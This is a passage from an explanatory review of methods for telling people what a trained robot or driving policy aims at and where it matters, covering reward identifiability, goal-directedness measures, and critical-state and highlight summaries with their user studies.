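- the negative of the copying reward, with a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

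These are therefore among the simplest pairs. We can also reverse the sign of a reward and have the planner treat it as if it had the original sign. This leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program, so simplicity cannot distinguish a goal from its opposite. In the two-merge example, simplicity gives no reason to prefer the explanation that the car has sensible weights and errs in merge B over the explanation that it has the opposite weights and a planner that gets nearly everything backwards.

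Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that any sensible account of a person's goals is considerably more complex than these absurd pairs, because it has to specify exactly how strong each bias is. This part is a conjecture and can be disputed, because if a goal produced the behaviour, the shortest program for the behaviour might include that goal. For instance, the shortest way to reproduce a network trained by reinforcement learning is probably to rerun its training code, which contains the stated reward. The sensible account would then be about as simple as the absurd ones, but simplicity would still give no reason to prefer it. The objection also doesn't carry over to a cloned network, because its training code contains recordings and no reward.

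A passenger who learns both the reward and the planner may not care which reward-planner pair is the true one, since all the pairs that produce the same policy also produce the same predictions. Objective communication leaves out the planner and has people assume a perfect one. If a robot errs in regular ways, people would need to hear about the planner most.

People can infer one another's goals, and they often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions and think the next step is to find a minimal set of them. Passengers presumably bring similar assumptions to a car, such as that it is trying not to hit anything. These are reasonable beliefs about what the engineers intended, but a network trained on recordings need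 not conform to them.

### A reward as complex as the policy

In a 2017 footnote, Huang and colleagues noted that using a weighted sum of features loses no generality. This seems to clash with Huang's later decision to exclude learned policies. If the only feature is "does what the policy would do", with a weight of 1, the weighted sum is the copying reward, and every deterministic policy is optimal for its own copying reward.

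But the method of Huang and colleagues also assumes that the passenger already knows the features and has to learn only their weights. A passenger who knew the feature "does what the policy would do" would already know the policy and have nothing left to learn. So the footnote is right that a suitable reward always exists, but, as the later limitation says, there is not always one that objective communication can use.

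The more features a reward has, the less it explains, because its weights can be chosen to make more policies optimal. Suppose the car faces 20 different merges and has two options in each, so there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, deterministic policies. Let falling in behind score zero, and let going ahead score a weighted sum of *d* features, with weights of either sign. If the merges are varied enough, a standard theorem in geometry shows that the number of policies that some choice of weights makes uniquely optimal is twice the number of ways to choose fewer than *d* things from 19.

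| Features | Policies that some weights make uniquely optimal | Share of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 0.004% |
| 5 | 10,072 | 1% |
| 10 | 524,288 | 50% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 100% |

If two features such as time and closeness fit the car's choices in all 20 merges, the fit is very unlikely to be an accident, and a passenger who learns the two weights can work out all 20 choices. If the fit takes ten features, a car whose choice at each merge was fixed by a single coin toss would have had an even chance of fitting just as well. With 20 features, some set of weights always fits, and the passenger has to learn as many weights as there are merges.

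A trained network is unlikely to match a two-feature reward in every merge. It might match such a reward in 19 merges out of 20, and the reward could still be useful to a passenger, especially one who also knew about the exception.

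## How can one measure whether a policy is close to having an objective?

If a reward can be useful to passengers even when the car sometimes departs from it, we need to know how close a policy comes to optimising that reward, and how close is enough for an explanation. Most theorists measure closeness by how far the policy falls short of the maximum reward. But a policy can earn almost the maximum and still be hard to predict, so passengers have more use for a measure of how well the reward predicts what the policy does.

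### How much reward the policy gives up

Let *J*\*(*r*) be the highest expected return that any policy can earn under a reward *r*, and *J*^π(*r*) the return that the policy π earns. The suboptimality gap is

*J*\*(*r*) − *J*^π(*r*)

The gap is zero if π is optimal for *r*. Kim and colleagues choose a tolerance ε and keep every reward whose gap is at most ε. Lazzati and colleagues use the same gap to grade rewards and call it reward compatibility.

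Without some tolerance, a single exception can rule out every useful reward. Lazzati and colleagues use a case like the following in a proof. A car faces 1,000 equally common situations and can yield or go in each. The reward has one feature, whether the car yields, with a weight between −1 and 1. If the car always yields, every weight from 0 to 1 makes its behaviour optimal. If it goes in just one situation, only a weight of 0 does. But with a weight of 1, the car's average reward is only 0.001 below the maximum, so a small tolerance again allows the obvious description, "it likes to yield".

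Allowing some tolerance helps less with the two-merge car, which goes ahead in merge A and falls in behind in merge B. Suppose the two merges are equally common and *a* is 1. The table shows which values of *b* each tolerance allows, where ε is the average reward given up per merge.

| Tolerance ε | Values of *b* admitted |
|---|---|
| below 2 | none |
| 2 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 1 to 3 |
| 3 | 0 to 4 |
| 5 | 0 to 7 |

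More rewards qualify under a looser tolerance, but still none that predicts both choices. A passenger who believes a value between 2 and 6 predicts both merges incorrectly.

It is also hard to say what counts as a small gap. Dividing both weights by 100 divides every gap by 100 without changing any decision. Kim and colleagues fix the scale by making all the rewards add up to 1, but they still need to know how suboptimal each demonstrator is. If nobody knows, they suggest starting with a loose tolerance and tightening it while checking how well the result performs.

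Comparing the policy with random behaviour gives a more meaningful scale. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) scores random performance 0 and the best performance the agent's own abilities allow 1, so a clumsy agent that does its best still scores 1. If the best possible policy is given the score of 1 instead, the two-merge car scores −1 at *b* = 2, because the best policy earns 4 over the two merges, coin tosses earn 2 on average, and the car earns 0. The car does worse than coin tosses under every sensible pair of weights, which is hard to see from a gap of 2 per merge.

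Even a tiny gap does not guarantee good predictions. In an example from Lazzati and colleagues, someone who can choose a muffin, a cake or a soup always eats the muffin. One reward gives 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and 0 for the soup. Another gives 0.99 for the muffin, 0 for the cake and 1 for the soup. Both have a gap of 0.01, whereas a third reward, with 0 for the muffin and 1 for the cake, has a gap of 1. The third reward is the worst description of someone who likes muffins, and its larger gap correctly reflects this. But an observer who expects optimal behaviour will always wrongly predict cake under the first reward and soup under the second.

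The gap is also an average, so it can hide a serious mistake in a rare situation. Two policies with similar gaps may need monitoring in different situations.

Engineers also cannot compute the gap from recordings alone, because *J*\*(*r*) depends on what would have happened if the robot had acted differently. Lazzati and colleagues prove this with a robot that always takes the same action. The gap is 0 if the action it never tries leads somewhere worthless, and 1 if it leads somewhere valuable. Recordings of the robot would be the same in both cases, so Lazzati and colleagues propose reporting the smallest and largest gaps that the recordings allow. A simulator avoids the problem if it correctly predicts the results of the untried actions.

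Even with loose tolerances, combining several imperfect demonstrators who share a goal can give a precise answer. Kim and colleagues tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one shortcut. They measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short under the inferred reward. The shortfall was 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with 20, while a maximum-entropy method stayed at about 0.55 throughout. The improvement depends on a true reward that all the demonstrators approximate, which someone explaining a single trained network can't assume exists.

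### How well the reward predicts the policy

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the improvement in prediction that comes from assuming a goal instead of guessing at random. For a reward *U* and a policy π that chooses among *k* actions at each step,

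MEG(π) = max over β of E[ Σ ( ln π_β(*a* | *s*) − ln(1/*k*) ) ]

The sum runs over the decisions in a task, and E averages over what π does. π_β is the Boltzmann policy for *U*, with β equal to 1/*T*, so β = 0 gives random choice. Because the score is the maximum over β, an incompetent agent can still count as having a goal, and doubling every reward leaves the score unchanged.

In their example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which holds cheese. It earns +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 otherwise, and it goes the right way 80% of the time. The best β is ln 2, because a mouse following the Boltzmann policy then also goes the right way 80% of the time. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69 for random guessing. The score is the difference, 0.19 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). A mouse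 that always finds the cheese scores 0.69 nats, the maximum for one choice between two options.

A constant reward always scores zero because it predicts nothing, although its suboptimality gap is also zero, which would count as a perfect fit. MEG also gives lower scores to goals that are easier to reach. MacDermott and colleagues tested optimal policies in a small grid with a cliff along the top row and a wind that blew towards it. As they widened the goal from one square to four, the score for the true reward fell because more policies would have done well. The score for the best-fitting reward stayed high because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, and a reward for only those squares predicted its path better than the true reward did. The same would apply to a robot arm rewarded only for getting the bottle into the basket.

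For the two-merge car, the score depends on whether we allow the car to count as minimising a reward. If it has to maximise a reward with non-negative weights, the score is 0, because, as we saw earlier, no such reward gives the two observed choices a joint probability above the 25% that coin tosses would give. But the formula also allows negative β, which describes an agent that prefers low rewards. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 4, the reward for going ahead is −4 in merge A and +2 in merge B, and the reward for falling in behind is 0 in both. The car takes the option with the lower reward both times, so as β becomes more negative, the score approaches its maximum of 2 ln 2, about 1.39 nats over both merges.

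MacDermott and colleagues note in a footnote that a policy can score just as highly for minimising a reward as for maximising it. This fits their aim of measuring how unlikely the performance is to be an accident. They suggest making the score negative whenever the policy earns less than random behaviour would, which would give the car −1.39 at *b* = 4. The car would still score +1.39 for maximising the perverse reward with *a* = −1 and *b* = −4. Anyone who wants an explanation for passengers therefore has to rule out negative weights before computing the score.

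The score also depends on which variables the reward may use. If the reward may depend on the robot's actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because a reward for copying the policy's actions makes that policy optimal. If the reward leaves out something the policy optimises for, the score may be misleadingly low. Two almost identical policies can also get very different scores if they differ in the first step and so spend their time in different places.

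### Comparing a goal with a simple rule

A reward can predict far better than chance and still be a poor explanation, because a short rule might predict better. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare the two directly. A "device" in their sense maps inputs to outputs by a rule, while an "agent" optimises some goal with occasional errors. They average the probability of the observed behaviour over many possible devices to get *M_d*, do the same over many possible agents to get *M_g*, and treat the two kinds of explanation as equally likely beforehand. Bayes' rule then gives

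P(agent | behaviour) = *M_g* / (*M_g* + *M_d*)

They applied this to a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the four balloons, and the possible rules chose a move from the last move and whatever was in front of the triangle. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the formula gave odds of about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. When it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, the odds rose to about 98,000 to 1, because that balloon was so hard to reach by following a rule. The formula classified a triangle that followed the walls as a device. The rule "when there is a wall in front, turn" predicts its moves better than a goal of avoiding walls does.

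In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon, then changed course for another. It qualified as an agent only if the formula allowed goals to change partway. A robot that pursues a simple goal at each moment could therefore fail a test that assumes a single fixed goal.

We can apply the same formulas to the two-merge car after watching each merge ten times. If the candidate agents are a hurried driver with *b* = 1 and a cautious one with *b* = 8, the evidence favours a device by about 32,000 to 1, and the rule "ahead in A, behind in B" is the better explanation. But if we add a driver with *b* = 4, the odds become about 2 to 1 in favour of an agent. This happens because the formula allows any error rate up to 100%, and the *b* = 4 driver would be making an error at every merge. As with MEG, we have to exclude agents that reliably do the opposite of what they want.

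In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) assess a policy without fitting a goal to it. Their measure is the probability of getting the policy by optimising a random reward, divided by the probability of getting it by picking a policy at random. Because these probabilities are hard to calculate, they trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart in 10,000 random decision problems with ten states and four actions each. The best clue was whether the policy chose to stay where it was, which optimised policies did less often. They also trained classifiers on the internal activity of versions of LLaMA-2, a language model, and could distinguish versions trained on feedback about one word fragment per text from versions trained on feedback about every fragment.

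A high ratio suggests that a policy came from optimising something, but it doesn't identify the objective, so it gives us nothing to teach a passenger. The ratio also depends on how the random rewards are drawn. If every action in every merge gets its own random score, the two-merge policy is as likely to be optimal as any other deterministic policy, and the ratio is 1. If the rewards are built from random but sensible weights, the policy is never optimal, and the ratio is 0.

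*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The examples above partly support this, since the results changed with the variables, the signs and the candidate goals. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know whether a machine really has goals, but it matters less for explanation, which is for a particular person. Engineers can restrict the candidates to rewards that a passenger could understand, and ask whether any of those would help that passenger predict what the car will do.

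### Whether a fitted goal predicts new situations

All of these scores describe observed behaviour, but people want an objective for situations they have not seen. Several rewards may fit the observed behaviour but disagree about a new situation, as with the parked van. For such cases, *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes using the average of the rewards that fit. This gives a definite prediction, but averaging can't show that the robot will behave that way. *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) defines separate measures of the value an agent loses in training and in deployment, because a loss that is small in training may be larger in deployment.

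Even if a system is perfectly rational and its objective is known, its past behaviour may not show what it will do in new conditions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. The AI's objective is known, and it knows exactly what each treatment does for its usual patients. Doctors then want to use it for patients whose blood pressure is fixed by a second drug. Different beliefs about how blood pressure affects the disease are consistent with the AI's past choices, and they favour different treatments. On a scale where the best outcome is worth 1 and the worst 0, the AI might believe that one treatment is up to 0.8 better than the other or up to 0.4 worse.

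Bellot and colleagues call a system weakly predictable in a new situation if an observer can rule out at least one of its options, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. The medical AI is not even weakly predictable here. A passenger on an unfamiliar road has the same difficulty, since knowing how the car trades off time against distance doesn't reveal how the car predicts an oncoming lorry will react. Prediction tends to be easier when the new condition was already common in the old data.

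Experiments give more encouraging results. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) used reinforcement learning to train 108 networks to reach a particular object in a maze, such as a red cross. They then trained some of the networks again with a different object. Next, they put each network in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, making 100 attempts for each of 276 pairs. Some objects had colours or shapes that no network had seen in training.

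Training did not require a network to have consistent preferences among these objects. To test for them, the researchers gave each object a score, as chess ratings do for players, so that the difference between two scores sets the probability of choosing one object over the other. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs. For 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object a network would reach more often. No scores could have fitted a network that preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses, just as no sensible weights fit the two-merge car.

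This is good evidence that networks can have goals that carry over to situations outside their training, even when nobody chose those goals. It also shows why the training reward can be a poor guide to them. Networks trained in two stages kept some attraction to the colour or shape of their first object, and a model that considered only the last stage predicted their choices less well. However, the 89.73% figure counts a pair as correct if the prediction matches the more frequent choice, so individual attempts would be harder to predict. The scores also don't predict the route. Brown and Young used one kind of network, one training algorithm and one type of maze, a very different setting from a robot in a kitchen.

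### A test before teaching an objective

These results suggest a test that engineers could run before telling anyone what a robot's objective is. They would first choose a small family of rewards that the intended audience could understand, fixing the signs of the weights and leaving out the robot's own actions. They would then fit the weights to recordings of the trained robot rather than to an optimiser's trajectories, which would not show the robot's mistakes.

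The fitted reward has to predict the policy's behaviour in situations that were not used to fit it. Holding back random merges makes the test too easy, because they resemble the merges used for fitting. It would be better to hold back whole types of situation, such as parked vans or narrow bridges, and to include cases where rewards that fit about equally well predict different behaviour. Otherwise the test could miss goal misgeneralisation, as a test on CoinRun's training levels would have.

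For each held-out situation, engineers would compare the best action under the fitted reward with the robot's actual action, and count the matches. They should report the counts by type of situation, with dangerous situations listed separately. If 300 randomly chosen merges produce no mismatch, engineers can be 95% confident that the mismatch rate for merges of that kind is below 1%. A situation that comes up once in 10,000 merges would probably not appear among the 300, so engineers would have to stage it.

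The reward should also predict the policy's actions better than some simple alternatives: always predicting the most common action, copying the most similar recorded case, and using a rule about as short as the reward itself. The two-merge car fails this test because a one-line rule predicts its actions better than a reward with any sensible weights, so passengers should be told the rule. A car that matches its reward in 19 merges out of 20 might pass, depending on what it does in the other one. The reward is a good explanation if the car only waits too long in that merge, but if it pulls out in front of a lorry, a safety driver needs to hear about that merge first.

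## Can people be shown the situations that matter most to the policy?

If no simple reward predicts what the robot does, engineers can still show people its policy by letting them watch it act in a few situations. Huang proposes this for black-box policies, although each example of a flexible enough network's behaviour shows only what it does in that state. Learning a policy from examples is harder than learning an objective, because a passenger has to infer a network's parameters rather than a few weights, and no small set of examples identifies those parameters.

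In the earlier example of 20 merges, if the car optimises a reward with two features, a teacher needs to show only two well-chosen merges for the passenger to work out the other 18 choices. But if all possible policies are equally likely, showing ten merges still leaves 1,024 policies, and the passenger can predict each of the other ten choices no better than chance.

This argument concerns what a network could do, but trained networks usually behave more regularly. For instance, the maze networks that Brown and Young trained had fairly consistent preferences even among objects with unfamiliar colours and shapes. People can therefore learn something about similar situations from an example, but not how far the similarity extends.

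### What makes a state critical

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) argue in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* that in most situations it hardly matters what the robot does. A car alone on a motorway can speed up a little or drift slightly to one side without consequences, but a car following another has to brake if the one in front brakes hard. They call a state critical if the policy greatly prefers one or a few actions to all the others. Engineers show people the critical states and tell them that only these and similar states are critical. People can then infer that the policy has no strong preference in the remaining states, which are the vast majority.

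The thesis illustrates this with a robot that can move only up or right on a grid with two goals, one worth 10 and the other worth 1. The only critical state is the last square from which the robot can still reach the better goal, because a wrong move there commits it to the worse one.

Huang and colleagues give two definitions. By the first, a state *s* is critical if

*H*(π(·|*s*)) < *t*

where *H* is the entropy of the policy's action probabilities and *t* is a threshold. Entropy is zero if the policy always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. By the second definition, *s* is critical if

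max over *a* of *Q*(*s*, *a*) − average over *a* of *Q*(*s*, *a*) > *t*

so that acting at random would turn out much worse than taking the best action.

Ordinary reinforcement learning can produce a policy that gives nearly all its probability to one action in every state, which would make every state critical by the first definition. Huang and colleagues therefore trained their policies with an entropy bonus, so that the networks learned to act randomly where doing so barely reduced their reward. They still found the Q-value gap more reliable. A policy can raise its entropy without changing its behaviour, for example by spreading its probability over steering commands beyond the limit at which the simulator clips them.

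Many critical states look alike, so the method groups them before choosing which to show. For a driving policy, Huang and colleagues recorded 10,000 time steps, kept the 10% with the largest Q-value gaps and sorted these into ten clusters. They measured similarity by the output of the network's last hidden layer, from which the network computes its action. They then showed people the most critical state from each cluster.

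Suppose a car's critical states show it stopping at red lights, at crossings with pedestrians and at empty crossings. One person might refuse to ride in it because it shouldn't stop at an empty crossing. Another might accept the ride but be ready to brake for people who cross elsewhere, because none of the critical states showed that situation.

Huang and colleagues describe what a passenger who has seen the car's critical states should do during the drive. If the choice of action seems unimportant, the passenger can leave the car alone. If it seems important, the passenger can trust the car when it has already shown the right action in a similar critical state, but should take control immediately when none of the critical states was similar. Someone who had not seen the critical states could not tell these last two situations apart and would be tempted to take over in both.

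### How people responded to critical states

The first of two experiments tested whether people notice faults in a set of critical states. It used Pong, a video game in which each player moves a paddle to return a ball. Huang and colleagues built the sets by hand so that each contained at most one error. They divided 72 people, recruited online, into six groups. One group saw a correct set, and four saw faulty ones. One faulty set lacked a critical state, two included an unimportant state (one a mild version of the error, the other a blatant one), and one showed the policy taking the wrong action. The sixth group learned only that the policy wins 95% of its games. Everyone then rated their trust and said whether they would take control in each of six situations, two of which were truly critical.

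Compared with the group that saw the correct set, people who saw the wrong action trusted the policy less, were less willing to deploy it and thought it needed more help (p < 0.0001 for each). Missing or unnecessary critical states had no significant effect on these ratings. People who saw sets with these errors took control somewhat more often in the critical situations, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.11). With about 12 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The result is still worrying because the method relies on supervisors noticing what is missing.

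Almost half of the people who saw the policy handle critical situations correctly would still have taken control in a similar one.

In the second experiment, which used real networks, Huang and colleagues trained one driving policy for 10,000 iterations and another for 3,000. The better policy crashed once per 700 time steps on average and the worse one once per 640, but the worse one failed in some simple traffic situations that the better one could handle. Many crashes were unavoidable because the car could only steer and all the other cars were slower. Sixty people each judged both policies. A third saw ten critical states per policy, a third saw a minute of continuous driving, and a third saw randomly chosen states.

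People who had seen critical states were more inclined to take control from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). The other two groups showed no significant difference. The critical-states group also rated the better policy higher on trust, but not significantly.

This is encouraging, since crash rates that differ by only 9% are hard to tell apart by watching. However, the statistical test seems to have counted each person's 14 answers separately, and averaging them first would have been stricter. People shown critical states were also less inclined than the other groups to take control of either policy (p = 0.006). Huang and colleagues interpret this as greater trust, but it is an improvement only if the other groups' extra takeovers were unnecessary. The experiment did not test this, because people said what they would do but the consequences were not played out.

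### Highlights of a policy's behaviour

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, developed a similar method that shows short clips instead of single states, because one frame of a moving car reveals little. They define the importance of a state as

max over *a* of *Q*(*s*, *a*) − min over *a* of *Q*(*s*, *a*)

The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm runs the policy in simulation and keeps a fixed number of clips, each built around an important state. When it finds a state more important than the least important one in the summary, it replaces the less important state's clip. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar state already in the summary, so that the summary doesn't fill up with nearly identical situations.

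Which states count as important depends heavily on the formula used to measure importance. Suppose a car has four possible actions: carry on, speed up, brake or steer right. Each is worth 0 if it is safe and −100 if it causes a crash. The last column gives the entropy of a Boltzmann policy with a noise scale of 1.

| Situation | Safe actions | Best minus average | Best minus worst | Best minus second best | Entropy |
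|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road, barrier on the right | all but steering right | 25 | 100 | 0 | 1.10 |
| Car ahead brakes, right lane free | brake, steer right | 50 | 100 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Car ahead brakes, right lane occupied | brake | 75 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The HIGHLIGHTS formula gives all three situations equal importance, because in each of them some action would cause a crash. Amir and Amir acknowledge that the formula may make little sense when there are many possible actions, since the worst is one the agent would never consider. A later version subtracts the value of the second-best action instead of the worst. It gives no importance to the situation in which the driver must either brake or change lanes, although carrying on would be disastrous. Huang and colleagues' formulas rank the three situations more sensibly.

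Amir and Amir tested their summaries with three agents that had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games of Pac-Man. Forty people watched summaries of two agents at a time and chose which should play on their behalf, with a bonus for picking the better one. The odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of the agent's play. The opening clips misled people, probably because the best agent took more risks early on. In a second experiment with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV helped people more than HIGHLIGHTS did in telling apart the two weakest agents, which were the hardest pair to distinguish.

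People's confidence did not reliably reflect their accuracy. When they compared the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games, they were more accurate with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but felt no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people think a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what it leaves out.

HIGHLIGHTS is still a standard baseline. *From Actions to Words* (2025), for example, compares text summaries against it. Other researchers have broadened the criteria for choosing moments. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argues that a large difference in value should not be the only criterion, and Saulières also lists summaries made of landmarks, or milestones the agent tries to reach.

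### Comparing two policies, or several robots

Picking the better of two agents is harder when both are competent. They tend to face the same important moments and handle them the same way, so their separate summaries look alike even if the agents differ elsewhere. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021) looks for states in which two agents choose different actions. Its algorithm, DISAGREEMENTS, lets one agent play and checks at each step which action the other would choose. When the actions differ, it lets the second agent continue for a few steps, then compares the states the two have reached. A disagreement is important if both agents' Q-values, put on a common scale, are much higher for one of those states than for the other. People then see both continuations on the same screen.

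In the game Frogger, where a frog has to cross a road and a river, 74 people compared three agents in pairs and tried to pick the better one. Those who saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries struggled, even though one agent scored about twice as much as either of the others, because a single clip of it hopping between logs had made it look indecisive. Those who saw disagreements between the agents did significantly better on all three pairs. In a second experiment, 45 people judged which of two highway-driving agents gave higher priority to, for instance, keeping its distance. Disagreements helped significantly with only one of the two pairs tested, and that advantage arose mostly because one HIGHLIGHTS summary happened to show its agent only in the bottom lane.

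Contrastive summaries are well suited to checking what each software update has changed. Reinforcement learning fixed old failures in the robot planner described earlier but also introduced new ones, and a summary of disagreements between the two versions would concentrate on such changes. Engineers could also compare a robot with a planner that optimises its training reward. For the two-merge car trained with *b* = 7, the comparison would show merge A to a safety driver, because that is where the training reward is wrong. This would require a simulator in which the planner can find the optimal action.

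For teams of robots, the order of events can matter more than any single moment. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) summarises the behaviour of teams in which each robot acts on what it can observe nearby. The method records which robots complete which tasks and draws a diagram with an arrow from one task to another wherever the first came earlier. Tasks without a path of arrows between them have no known order. The method needs a log of completed tasks but no Q-values, so it would also work for robots trained by imitation.

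Twenty people answered questions such as whether one task must always come before another. They averaged 4.25 correct answers out of 6 with summaries based on these diagrams, and 3.1 with a separate flowchart for each robot. Both methods showed people what was likely to happen, but with the flowcharts they had to work out how the robots cooperated. The experiments covered only grid worlds, and each diagram describes a single run. In a search-and-rescue task with nine robots, 100 runs produced 100 different diagrams. Showing people the three most frequent plans, as Boggess and colleagues did, would leave out most of such a team's behaviour.

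### When the policy has no Q-values

Methods that use Q-values need a stated reward, because Q-values are expected returns. The policy does not have to be optimal for that reward, since every policy has an expected return. This is a clear advantage over communicating an objective. But a trained network gives only estimates of its Q-values, and these may be wrong in the same states as its actions.

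The two-merge car trained with *b* = 7 goes ahead in merge A, which earns 10 units less reward than falling in behind. If the car always takes the action with the highest estimated Q-value, its estimates must favour going ahead. If they favour it strongly, merge A counts as critical and people can see the mistake in the summary, but if they favour it only slightly, the summary leaves merge A out. Amir and Amir raise a related concern, that a poorly trained agent's estimates may not mark as important the states that people would, and suggest combining the estimates of several agents.

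Policies trained by imitation have no Q-values, so only the definition based on entropy can apply to them. According to *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025), the lowest training loss a VLA can reach equals the entropy of the recorded actions, given the image and the instruction. A network that reaches this loss reproduces the proportions of actions in the recordings, so its entropy is low wherever the demonstrators agreed, whether or not the choice mattered.

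Suppose every demonstrator holds the wheel steady on an empty road, but at a fallen branch half steer left around it and half steer right. The clone's entropy is close to 0 on the empty road and 0.69 at the branch. A list of its lowest-entropy states would include the road, where a small deviation is harmless, and leave out the branch, where driving straight would damage the car. Huang and colleagues say their approach applies to policies trained with an entropy bonus, and this example shows why that restriction matters.

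Researchers measure entropy in vision-language-action models (VLAs) and interpret it as uncertainty. *AWARE* (2026) computes an "action entropy" for each part of the planned movement. In some models, this comes from the predicted actions. In models that generate smooth motion from random noise, it comes from earlier tokens that the motion generator uses as input, so it is not the entropy of the robot's actions. A high value may still be a useful warning of uncertainty, but a low value doesn't show that the situation is critical.

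Engineers could use a simulator to estimate how much an imitation policy's choice of action matters in a given situation. They would pause the simulated robot there, force it to take each of several alternative actions, let the policy continue and count how often the task succeeds. The differences between these success rates would replace the Q-value gap. However, someone would have to define success in a way that accounts for any damage done along the way.

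### What a summary leaves out

A passenger who notices that a situation is missing from a summary can't tell why. In the driving experiment, people saw 10 of the about 1,000 states that met the threshold. A pedestrian stepping out between parked cars might be missing because the policy has no strong preference there, or because the scene belongs to a cluster represented by a pedestrian on a crossing. The passenger should take over in the first case but not in the second. Huang and colleagues recognise that spotting missing states puts a heavy burden on the user, and suggest modelling how people generalise and adding examples to correct their mistakes.

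A recording may lack rare situations because they did not come up. If a situation occurs once in 100,000 time steps on average, a recording of 10,000 steps has about a 90% chance of missing it.

A threshold set at a fixed percentage can also keep too many states. If the choice of action matters in only 2% of states, most of the top 10% must be unimportant. People are then supposed to treat the states kept as evidence that the policy has misunderstood the task.

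The clusters also work as intended only if people generalise in the same way as the network, which Huang states as an assumption. Tests of VLAs give reason to doubt this. Moving the camera, for example, made the VLA π0 fail in most attempts, although a person would consider the scene unchanged. Someone who had watched π0 pick up a bottle correctly would usually be wrong to expect it to do so again after the camera moved.

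*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) addresses situations that the agent never reaches in training. An agent that always starts in the top-left room of a maze may never enter the top-right room, so clips from its training runs cannot show what it would do there. The method pauses the agent at a random point, uses a separate exploration program to move it somewhere unusual, and then lets the policy continue. The examples stay realistic because they start from states that the agent can reach.

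The study compared ten clips of this kind with ten random clips and ten clips containing the lowest-entropy states. Participants then predicted the agent's behaviour from an unfamiliar starting room, where it performed badly. In one task they picked the agent's real continuation from three videos, and in the other they predicted whether it would succeed. The new clips helped in only one of the two tasks, even though conditions were favourable because the exploration program was written by hand to cover the whole maze evenly. The method also can't prepare people for a change that affects how the robot moves everywhere, such as a slippery floor.

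### Showing where the policy is likely to fail

A supervisor mostly wants to know where the robot will go wrong, but a good policy acts correctly in nearly all of its critical states. Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, design summaries for people who can take over from a robot for a limited time, with some penalty for doing so. They point out that a driver gains little from knowing that a car changes lanes for no reason on an open road, even though this behaviour is suboptimal.

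Researchers have proposed three ways to score a summary of an agent's behaviour and tested one of them on people. The tested method trains a simple classifier on the states and actions in the summary, then measures how well it predicts the agent's actions in other states. A search algorithm looks for the set of clips with the highest score. The method needs neither a reward nor Q-values, so engineers could use it for a policy trained by imitation.

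Menkes and colleagues built a driving agent with a deliberate flaw. It drove well in three lanes of a motorway, but in the leftmost lane it repeated a single action, either accelerating or slowing down. After watching a summary made of five clips, 160 participants saw pairs of situations and chose the one in which they would take over. Those who saw a high-scoring summary chose better than those who saw a low-scoring one (p = 0.02) and were more likely to identify the left lane as the problem.

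This experiment comes closest to what a safety driver needs, because it tested whether people step in at the right place. But it compared good summaries with ones chosen for their low scores, so we can't tell whether the method beats random clips. The flaw was also unusually easy to describe. In a pilot study, people who saw a collision in a summary tended to associate the agent with collisions and ignore its speed and lane changes. One dramatic clip may therefore mislead people about what usually goes wrong.

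For VLAs, engineers can report test results instead of choosing clips. Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, studied how people interpret such reports. They asked 112 people, recruited online, about 16 household tasks that real robots had attempted, and included 101 of the participants in the analysis. Before each video, participants saw some combination of the robot's estimated success rate, its most likely way of failing, and the same two facts for a similar task.

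Between 63% and 71% of people rated descriptions of failures as useful. But only the estimated success rate significantly improved predictions of whether the robot would succeed, and people who had it were right 61.9% of the time. Always predicting success would have been slightly more accurate, because the robots succeeded in about 66% of attempts on average. The 61.9% figure may understate people's understanding, because Sheidlower and colleagues inferred predictions from confidence ratings and counted a neutral rating as a prediction of failure. But the estimated success rates came from real test results, and a robot's own estimates would probably be less accurate.

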